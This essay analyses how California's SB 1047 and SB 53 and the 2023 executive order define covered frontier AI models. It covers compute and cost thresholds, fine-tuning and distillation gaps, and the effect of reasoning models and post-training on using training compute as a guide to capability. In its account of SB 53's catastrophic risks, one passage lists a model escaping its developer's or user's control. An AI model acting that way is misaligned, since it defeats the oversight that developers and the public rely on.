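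The fine-tuning threshold mainly determined who was responsible for a modified model. Whoever fine-tuned a covered model above both figures became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy as a "covered model derivative". The 5 June draft had set the threshold at 25% of the computing used for the original model. The final text instead used a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations, which is only 3% of the computing for an original trained with 10^27 operations.

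The Assembly committee doubted that such a high threshold made sense. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI guidance suggesting that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, starts to change a model's behaviour. By these figures, the original training used about 65 million times as many tokens. A company could therefore remain responsible for a model that someone else had changed substantially with far too little fine-tuning to reach the threshold.

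In August the drafters added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning. Nathan Calvin wrote *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In it he describes the condition as permanent protection for open-source developers and adds that each party had to reach the whole threshold through its own fine-tuning. Three unconnected companies could therefore each add 2 × 10^25 operations to a model in turn without any of them becoming its developer. If they had coordinated, the bill might have applied to them, because its definition of a "person" included groups acting in concert.

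The August change also seems to have introduced a drafting error. Under the final text, a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its safeguards was not a derivative. That cannot have been the intention, since Calvin presents the $10 million figure as relief for small fine-tuners and does not suggest that it also relieved the original developer. A court could have fixed this by following the bill's instruction to construe it liberally, or by treating the cheap copy as still a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

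These rules all assume that the important changes to a finished model are changes to its weights. The bill also addressed other changes, such as giving a model tools or combining it with other software, but it treated the result as a derivative however much computing the change involved. A second company that spent 10^26 operations improving a covered model without changing its weights would therefore not have become a developer under the fine-tuning route. Adding software to a model that was not covered would not have created a derivative, however much software was added.

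### Resetting the thresholds from 2027

SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the bill's two thresholds for computing operations by regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the thresholds of 10^26 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have stayed in force until it acted. The agency would have had to consider federal thresholds, the views of interested parties, and how much computing had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm.

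That last factor applied only to models the definition already covered. A dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would have fallen outside the definition, so it would not have counted. The agency could still have considered it, because its regulations also had to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

Unlike Commerce under the executive order, the California agency could change only two numbers and could not add a test of ability or a count of inference compute. It also could not change the dollar figures, which limited the effect of lowering the compute thresholds. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25, the EU's figure, to catch smaller models, runs between 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations would still not have been covered. Because of the $10 million condition, lowering the fine-tuning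 threshold would likewise have had no effect on runs below 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

The Assembly committee saw at least half of this problem, noting that the legislature might have to change the law if a 10^26-operation training run came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. It presented the fixed dollar figure mainly as reassurance to industry that no regulator could extend the bill to cheaper models.

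### The veto and the argument about small models

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's definition of covered models. He described the key question as whether to set the threshold by cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's actual risks regardless of them. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them.

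The message gives no example of a small dangerous model, but the point has some support. Concern about narrow models motivated the executive order's biological threshold, and distillation can make a small general model unusually capable. The bill's whistleblower clause also implied that models outside its definition might be dangerous, since it protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one that was "not a covered model". But the clause bound only developers of covered models and their contractors, so it would not have protected someone at a company that made only small models.

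Newsom's argument is much stronger, however, for specialized models than for small general-purpose ones. A small general-purpose model usually acquires an ability after larger models have it, because its developer either distills from them or waits for training methods to improve. Rules for the largest models would then cover the models in which a dangerous ability first appears, and would give regulators some warning before it spreads. A specialized model could be ahead of every general model in its own field, so oversight of large general models might give no warning.

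Newsom faulted the bill for missing smaller models, which is a stronger argument for widening the definition than for vetoing the bill. A performance criterion would have covered small general models, and a biological threshold would have covered some specialised ones. The legislature had dropped the performance criterion after critics complained that it might catch smaller models. In April, an industry coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce had told the Senate committee that the definition was too broad, and also too narrow because small models could pose much greater risks than large ones.

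Newsom preferred to look at how a system is used. Mowshowitz replied that restrictions on use come too late if developers have already built a dangerous system unsafely, since nobody can reliably enforce them on users or on the system. This objection is serious for the harms that SB 1047 addressed, because someone planning a biological attack would not register that use with regulators. It is weaker for the everyday decisions about people that Newsom also mentioned, where the user is typically a company or agency that regulators can find.

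The sponsors did not directly answer the point about small models. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He added that he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to amend the bill. Calvin called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. The closest argument to a substantive reply was one Wiener had made to the Senate committee in April. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute and that the largest existing models already showed warning signs, so it was sensible to begin testing with models above 10^26 operations. This argument justifies starting with large models, but it barely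 addresses specialised systems that need far less computing.

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, according to a later release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group produced the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues, which advised keeping the metric itself replaceable. SB 1047 would not have allowed the Government Operations Agency to replace the metric.

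## 2024 to 2026: capability comes to depend on more than pretraining

On 12 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Governor Newsom's decision, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The bill's thresholds were based on the number of operations used in training and their cost. Some of o1's improvement came from training after pretraining, and the rest came from using much more computation to answer each question. Other leading developers soon adopted both practices, and pretraining compute became a worse guide to what a model could do.

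### How reasoning models work

Developers make a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, using problems whose answers a program can check. Each attempt is often thousands of tokens long. After many rounds of training, the model tends to check its own work and change approach when it gets stuck, even if the developer never supplied examples of either behavior.

OpenAI reported results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, an earlier general model, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts. All three o1 figures come from the same model, so a law that counts training operations would treat it the same way each time.

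The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, with its weights and a description of the method. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning alone to its base model V3, with no worked solutions to imitate, and the share of AIME problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 71%. By DeepSeek's figures, V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations of pretraining. The further training for R1 took only about 5% more chip-hours.

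R1 still fits the executive order's description of how a dual-use foundation model is made. Its base model learned from broad data by self-supervision, and it has far more than "tens of billions" of parameters. But it matched o1 on many mathematics and coding tests after training with about a thirtieth of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. Reasoning models made the compute threshold a less reliable guide to capability well before they raised any problem for the order's wording about training methods.

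### What a longer answer costs

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter, so there is a short estimate for inference as well:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

For a model with 100 billion active parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

| Activity | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 500 | 10^14 |
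| A long chain of reasoning | 50,000 | 10^16 |
| 1,000 long attempts at one problem | 50 million | 10^19 |
| Training, for comparison | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 |

The thousand attempts take 100,000 times as much computing as the short answer, but only about a millionth as much as the training. A user can therefore improve the model's results on some tasks with far less computing than training requires. The total across all users can still be large, and producing 45 trillion tokens would take as much computing as training this model did.

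*Beyond Training* suggests that a system might need only 10^24 training operations for an ability that would otherwise take 10^26, if it makes up the difference with repeated sampling, longer reasoning or several models working together. A reduction that large seems unlikely to hold for every task. Extra attempts help most when successes are easy to recognise, for example by checking whether a program has broken into a test network. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that adding inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve, but that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of inference would make possible.

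### How developers divide the compute

Until recently, most language models received about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, which covers all later stages. This estimate comes from *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. Epoch AI dates the change to about September 2024, when new methods made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Developers could then reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

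Epoch AI illustrates this with approximate costs for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025. If pretraining cost $200 million and post-training $2 million, the new methods could give the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI had limited data and the size of the effect depends on the benchmark.

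The example also shows why adding reinforcement learning to the count, as California's SB 53 later did, solves only part of the problem. Both totals include post-training, yet the second is about a ninth of the first. SB 1047's $100 million cost condition falls between them, so it would have excluded the cheaper model though both perform equally well.

Post-training compute has since grown tenfold every four months, according to one estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that rate, post-training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. Growth would then have to slow, because tripling post-training compute from that point would double total training compute.

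According to the digital agency Digital Applied, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. The executive order's phrase "generally uses self-supervision" is ambiguous for such a model, because most of the operations went into a stage that relied largely on reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, Cursor started from the open weights of another developer's model, Kimi 2.5, continued pretraining it on code and then applied reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the result ranked third on an index of coding agents. Two companies had therefore each done part of the training, which SB 1047's definition handled badly.

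Composer is a specialised product, and it is harder to tell how the largest developers divide their compute. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute the major gains of the preceding months to more compute for reinforcement learning, while pretraining continued to become more efficient. The philosopher Toby Ord describes a similar break in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but Ord sees notably little progress in scaling it up since.

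The computation used in reinforcement learning is also harder to count. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token of an attempt, and training on that token takes about six more. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the total. If the developer generates ten attempts for each one used in training, generation's share rises to 77%. A rule that left out generation would then miss most of the computation, as would a rule that left out AlphaGo Zero's search.

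### Estimating the training compute of leading models

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI bases its estimates on the number of parameters and the amount of data when it knows both, or on the hardware and the length of the training run. Otherwise, it fits a curve to models whose compute and test scores it knows, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this last method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

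Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as o1, because their extra inference compute may alter the relationship between scores and training compute. A legal compute threshold relies on the same relationship to infer a model's ability from its training compute.

Its list from mid-2025 includes these estimates:

| Model | Training operations | Confidence |
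|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure, but probably above 10^25 | Speculative |

Epoch AI's full list has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic, have estimates above 10^26, and the likely range for Claude Opus 4 runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A few months later, Shen and Lim wrote in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that SB 53's thresholds captured three models, from companies including OpenAI and xAI. The OpenAI model was presumably GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI had estimated at below 10^26, though an error of the usual size would be enough to put it above. Ord puts GPT-4.5 at ten times the pretraining of GPT-4, whereas Epoch AI's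 figures for the two models imply a threefold increase in training compute.

Such uncertainty is normal. In its main database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it should be accurate within a factor of three, "Likely" within a factor of ten and "Speculative" within a factor of thirty. A model with a "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^26 operations may therefore still fall below 10^26.

### GPT-5 and the break in the trend

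OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. To continue the earlier trend, it would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. If so, a compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

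Epoch AI attributes this mostly to commercial pressure. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time than OpenAI could manage while facing competition, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training runs. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

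This evidence seriously weakens the assumption that pretraining compute is a good measure of capability, at least when developers differ in how they post-train their models or how much inference they allow, but it does not show that pretraining has stopped mattering. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model, GPT-6, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training could not keep growing so much faster than everything else.

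A September 2026 summary by Epoch AI lists Grok 4, xAI's July 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Larger runs may well have followed. A LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the guess is right, the largest runs are no longer publicly documented.

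### How many models exceed 10^26 operations

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives some idea of how many models to expect above compute thresholds by December 2026. It first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training length. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below that maximum much as they have been since 2010, and samples from that distribution to count the models above each threshold.

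| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

The forecast covers only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, and it counts each large training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, for instance, count as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. A law might count them separately, which would raise the total.

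The median scenario had about ten such models by the start of 2026, compared with the three that Shen and Lim counted in late 2025. Part of the gap could be because developers turned to post-training smaller models, and the rest could be because they did not disclose how much compute they used.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Critics had objected to compute thresholds before o1 appeared. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones trained with far more compute, so a fixed threshold soon stops separating the more dangerous models from the rest.

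Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) added the argument from inference, distinguishing between inference run after release and inference the developer runs internally. If most of the extra inference happens after release, when customers use the model, training-compute thresholds lose much of their purpose, because capability then depends on how much inference each user runs. If the developer uses it internally, for example to generate better training data, the effect is less clear, because the work is still part of making the model and a well-drafted rule could count it.

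Some of the 2026 literature extends these objections. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that more efficient architectures may make the count less relevant to what regulators want to achieve. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model;
- reusing components of existing models;
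- expanding a model that already exists;
- using more inference than would normally be efficient.

A developer might also deliberately keep its compute just under the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" at 10^26 operations, which gives developers an incentive to do this.

Defenders of compute thresholds, including Heim and Koessler and the Institute for Law & AI, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy and support its use mainly as a first filter. Such a filter can flag many harmless models without much damage, since later tests will clear them. It fails when a dangerous model falls below the threshold and nobody examines it.

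The dispute is therefore largely about whether the first models to reach a dangerous ability will be above the threshold. Ordinary efficiency gains mostly let smaller models catch up with abilities that regulators could already have seen in larger ones, so they don't resolve the dispute. Regulators would have little warning, though. Epoch AI expects, in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, that frontier abilities will become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. GPT-5 is a harder case for defenders of the threshold, because OpenAI used less compute for it than for its previous best model. If that became common, the first model with a dangerous ability might never reach the threshold.

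The defenders can partly answer Ord by pointing to falling inference costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A result that takes $10,000 of inference today might therefore cost between $11 and $1,100 a year from now. Wealthy users can get an ability early by spending heavily on inference, but many others can soon afford it too. Inference spending is therefore a poor permanent boundary, although falling costs do not restore the link between training compute and ability.

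There are also reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it, and no single number can meet both needs for long. As chips become cheaper, more models exceed 10^26 operations, so regulators would have to raise the figure to keep it selective. But dangerous abilities need fewer operations as training methods improve, which is a reason to lower it.

An operations count would also be a flawed measure of inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Operations alone would have understated the growth because inference capacity also depends on memory and communication between chips.

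### What the California Report concluded

The group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took a position between the two sides. In its June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues concluded that policymakers should not rely on training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They credited it with three strengths: it can be measured with established methods, it can be estimated before training, and those who run or monitor computing facilities may be able to verify it.

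The report also listed weaknesses of training-compute thresholds. Models for text, images and other media use very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms may force frequent updates to the threshold. Training compute is also a poor guide to how widely people will use a model, which affects how much harm it can do. The report added that the shift towards inference makes these problems worse, as do distillation and synthetic data, which make training compute harder to count. Some of its own examples of frontier models illustrate the difficulty, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with only about 32 billion parameters.

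The report found the alternatives promising but not yet ready to use. Tests of dangerous abilities match the purpose of a safety law more closely, but experts have not agreed on which tests to trust. Measures of a model's impact on society have a similar advantage, but the developer of an open model may not know who is using it. The report warned against general measures of company size, because a small company can build an influential model, while a large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. It favored starting with the purpose of the rule and choosing a measure to fit.

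Verification is still the weakest of the three strengths attributed to compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators still rely on figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of checking them. The California group had warned that rules may fail through widespread non-compliance when companies can decide for themselves whether they are covered, citing an earlier AI rule in New York.

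*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI by performance instead of compute. A general-purpose model or system qualifies if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would cover a strong model however little compute its training took, and it adjusts automatically as the field advances. Because it includes systems as well as models, it can take account of the tools and inference that a product adds. But it has the same timing problem as SB 1047's performance route.

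### What the leading companies spend

The assumption that the leading developers spend the most on computing has held up much better. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million over roughly comparable twelve-month periods.

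Denain and Wu then estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, with wide margins of error. Much of the remainder paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A threshold based on a model's own training run therefore counts only a small part of the computing used to develop the model. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can run fewer of its own and spend far less.

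Spending has continued to climb. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers as well as research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together controlled around 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that Google and Meta together owned about another third.

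A legal test based on a company's total spending on AI compute would not depend on how the company divided that money between pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. It would also leave out a large manufacturer that was only trying out AI, which would avoid the California Report's objection to using headcount. It could still miss a low-spending follower such as DeepSeek, and regulators would need another way to choose which of a covered company's models to examine.

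## September 2025: California's SB 53 combines "foundation model" with a compute count

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Which developers it covers depends on a chain of definitions in section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which combines the academic concept of a foundation model with the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law also measures company size, using revenue rather than spending on AI, but revenue affects only how many duties a covered developer has.

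### The chain of definitions

Each term in the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), builds on the one before it:

- An "artificial intelligence model" is an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.
- A "foundation model" is an artificial intelligence model that meets three conditions: its training used "a broad data set", its makers "designed" it "for generality of output", and people can adapt it to many "distinctive tasks".
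- A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- A "frontier developer" is a person, which includes a company, who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to train it.
- A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

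All frontier developers must publish a short report on each frontier model they release and tell the state about serious incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

The first definition excludes very little. Like SB 1047's, it does not require a neural network, and because it describes a "system", it could arguably include a network together with the search procedure or other software that runs with it. The second definition depends partly on how the model was trained. A system trained with 10^28 operations is a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model, so it must have learned from a broad data set. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, had no such condition, because its final text counted operations and dollars for any AI model.

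Because the definition includes the words "intends to use", a company can become a frontier developer as soon as it starts a sufficiently large training run. This avoids the timing problem of capability tests. As with SB 1047, the wording works best for a planned run. A company that keeps adding to a model may become a frontier developer only when the model's total training compute passes 10^26 operations.

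### What changed from the 2023 order

| Executive order, section 3(k) | SB 53 | Kind of element |
|---|---|---|
| "trained on broad data" | "trained on a broad data set" | Method |
| "generally uses self-supervision" | No equivalent | Method |
| "at least tens of billions of parameters" | More than 10^26 operations | Scale |
| "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Capability |
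| No equivalent | "designed for generality of output" | The maker's purpose |
| High performance at dangerous tasks | No equivalent in the definition | Capability |

The three conditions for a foundation model closely follow a definition that the European Parliament proposed for the EU AI Act in 2023. Parliament's version referred to broad data "at scale". California left out "at scale" and instead put a compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model.

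SB 53 drops self-supervision, which was the order's most explicit reference to how developers make language models, so no one has to decide when a model "generally uses" it. Under SB 53, the model only has to have been trained on a broad data set at some point, whatever share of the operations that stage took. Because SB 53 counts operations instead of parameters, it also covers small networks with very long training, which the order's parameter minimum could have excluded.

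The order's capability element did not disappear entirely. SB 53 uses similar dangers to define "catastrophic risk", the subject of most of the duties. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
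- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

These abilities affect what a frontier developer must assess and report, but not who counts as one. A model that has all three abilities is not a frontier model under the law if its training took 9 × 10^25 operations. If it caused a serious incident, the law would encourage its developer to report the incident but not require it, and only if the developer was already a frontier developer because of another model.

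SB 53 does not cover specialised models at any scale, because they lack broad training data and were not designed for general output. It also has no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models. Newsom warned about "smaller, specialized models" in his veto message, yet the law he signed a year later excludes small models by its compute threshold and specialised models by its definition of a foundation model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation, but it did not mention specialised models.

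Lawmakers had pretraining in mind, although the definitions don't use the word. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes foundation models as tools "pre-trained on extensive datasets" that developers can fine-tune for specific tasks. It also attributes progress in AI mostly to scaling, and concludes from this that the frontier models at any time are generally those that take the most compute to train. A court might consult the analysis if the statute were unclear, but the statute uses the broader word "trained", and the analysis would be weak grounds for narrowing it.

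One of the committee's examples also undermines its inference. The committee lists DeepSeek-R1 as a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But R1's training took roughly a thirtieth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, so R1 is not a frontier model under the bill the committee was analysing.

### "Data set" and "designed for"

SB 53 refers to a "broad data set", where the order referred to "broad data". In machine learning, a data set is usually a collection assembled before training. The phrase fits pretraining well, and it also fits distillation if the developer first collects the teacher model's answers. It fits less well when a model learns from its own attempts, because the model produces those during training.

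The difference may not matter in court. Developers often store a model's attempts, and the definition does not require the collection to be complete before training starts. A large collection of practice problems could also count as a data set, even if the model has to find the answers itself. Internet text is a broad data set on any reading, so the law leaves the question open only for systems that never train on such text.

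Unlike the other conditions, "designed for generality of output" depends on what the developer was trying to build. Its main practical advantage is that the developer knows this before spending anything on training.

The disadvantage is that a model can turn out to be more general than its maker intended. Suppose a company trains a model on large amounts of code and technical writing, solely to detect software flaws, and the model also becomes good at chemistry. Under the order, the model's usefulness in many contexts would have satisfied the element on range of use. Under SB 53, the company could argue that it never designed the model to be general.

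A court could infer a model's purpose from the company's choices, marketing and internal documents instead of accepting the company's account. A developer that trained on most of the internet would struggle to show that it wanted a narrow tool. SB 53 also requires frontier developers to publish each model's intended uses, though a company disputing that the law covers it would have a reason to describe those uses narrowly.

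The word "output" is also ambiguous, because generality could refer to format or to subject matter. A coding model such as Cursor's Composer mainly produces code, but that code can serve almost any purpose.

The phrase "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" revives the Stanford idea of a base model that others adjust, which the order had dropped. In practice, the California phrase and the order's probably cover almost the same models, because a system that can already do many different things is usually adaptable. The law does not specify whether adaptation means further training or just different instructions.

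### What the operations count includes

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" toward the 10^26 threshold. A developer must therefore add the compute it uses for pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Neither the order nor Commerce's 2024 draft rule had settled whether to combine them.

The rule seems to cover the computing used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning as well as the computing used to train on them, since both are "for" reinforcement learning. Counting generation can decide whether the law applies. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, then uses 1.2 × 10^25 for the training steps in reinforcement learning. If the model generates ten attempts for each one it is trained on, generation takes another 4 × 10^25 operations. Including generation raises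 the total from 7.2 × 10^25 to 1.12 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26.

Other kinds of computing fall outside the count, or probably do:

- Failed experiments and smaller trial runs are not part of the original training run.
- The computing that one model uses to write synthetic text for another model's pretraining is probably excluded too, since it comes before the training run.
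- Inference after release does not count, because running a model does not modify it.

Distillation is a larger gap. A student model that a developer trains from scratch on a teacher's answers is a new model, not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's training operations do not count toward the student's total. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Justin Curl (2025), a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, argues that officials may have to include them. Otherwise, he points out, a company could train a large model and distil it into a smaller one that has frontier abilities but falls outside the law. The company would still have trained the large model, so the gap is in the coverage of the small one, which may be the only one it releases.

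The rule also assumes that a model can be traced back through the earlier models it was built from. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and makes a second version from it with another 3 × 10^25. If the developer builds a third version from the second with 2 × 10^25 more, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the third version is a frontier model. If the developer instead builds the third version from the base model with 3.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is only 9.5 × 10^25 and the model isn't covered, even though it might be just as capable.

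The counting rule otherwise depends less on pretraining than the definition of a foundation model does. A system trained in a single stage still has an original training run, and "other material modifications" can cover methods that nobody anticipated in 2025.

### Adapting someone else's model

The hardest question about the count is whose operations it includes. Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The statute describes the later modifications as ones "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and commentators disagree about whether the fine-tuning company's total includes the operations someone else used to make the earlier model.

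Curl thinks they seem to, and uses Airbnb as an example. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and its revenue is well above $500 million. If it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and the original training counted, it might technically become a large frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Neither Airbnb nor a regulator could easily check, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

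The example is hypothetical unless the Qwen model is close to the threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only two models with estimates above 10^26 operations, and neither had open weights at the time. Even if the Qwen model were close to the threshold, Airbnb's own fine-tuning would be a tiny part of the total. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 operations, so Airbnb would have to do that more than 160,000 times to reach 10^26 by itself.

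Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from the bill's final weeks in the legislature, takes the opposite view. It relies on the definition of a frontier developer, under which "the person" must have used, or intend to use, the required computing power. On this reading, a company with revenue above $500 million can avoid being a large frontier developer by licensing another company's base model and customising it. A commenter replied that the counting rule expressly includes the original training run, and asked why a company that fine-tunes a model should not have to count that run.

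The text offers support for both readings. In favor of the cumulative reading, "the original training run" appears without any mention of who carried it out, and the "preceding" model need not be the developer's own. The words "the developer applies" come later in the sentence and most naturally describe the modifications. In favor of the narrower reading, the duties fall on frontier developers, and it would be odd to say Airbnb "used" computing power that Alibaba used before Airbnb was involved.

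The two provisions can be reconciled by treating them as separate tests. The counting rule determines whether the adapted model is a frontier model, so it includes all the compute used to train the model. The definition of a frontier developer determines whether a particular company used enough of that compute itself. On this view, Airbnb's version of Qwen could be a frontier model without making Airbnb a frontier developer. The best objection is that the developer definition refers back to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the counting rule and therefore the original run. That reading is possible, but it stretches "the person has used" to cover compute that someone else used.

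The bill's drafting history also supports the narrower reading. The July text had a similar counting rule, but it lacked the words "the developer applies" and a separate requirement that the person had used the computing power. The drafters had added both by September. Each addition ties the computing more closely to a particular developer, so the drafters probably did not want another company's total to count toward a fine-tuner's.

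Curl warns, however, that under the narrower reading, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could offer models at or near the frontier with little oversight, because only their own fine-tuning would count. As under SB 1047, a model may also end up with no responsible developer. If one company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer. Even related companies might split the work this way, because SB 53 combines affiliates' revenues but has no similar rule for their computing, and section 22757.11 lacks SB 1047's provision treating groups that act in concert as one person.

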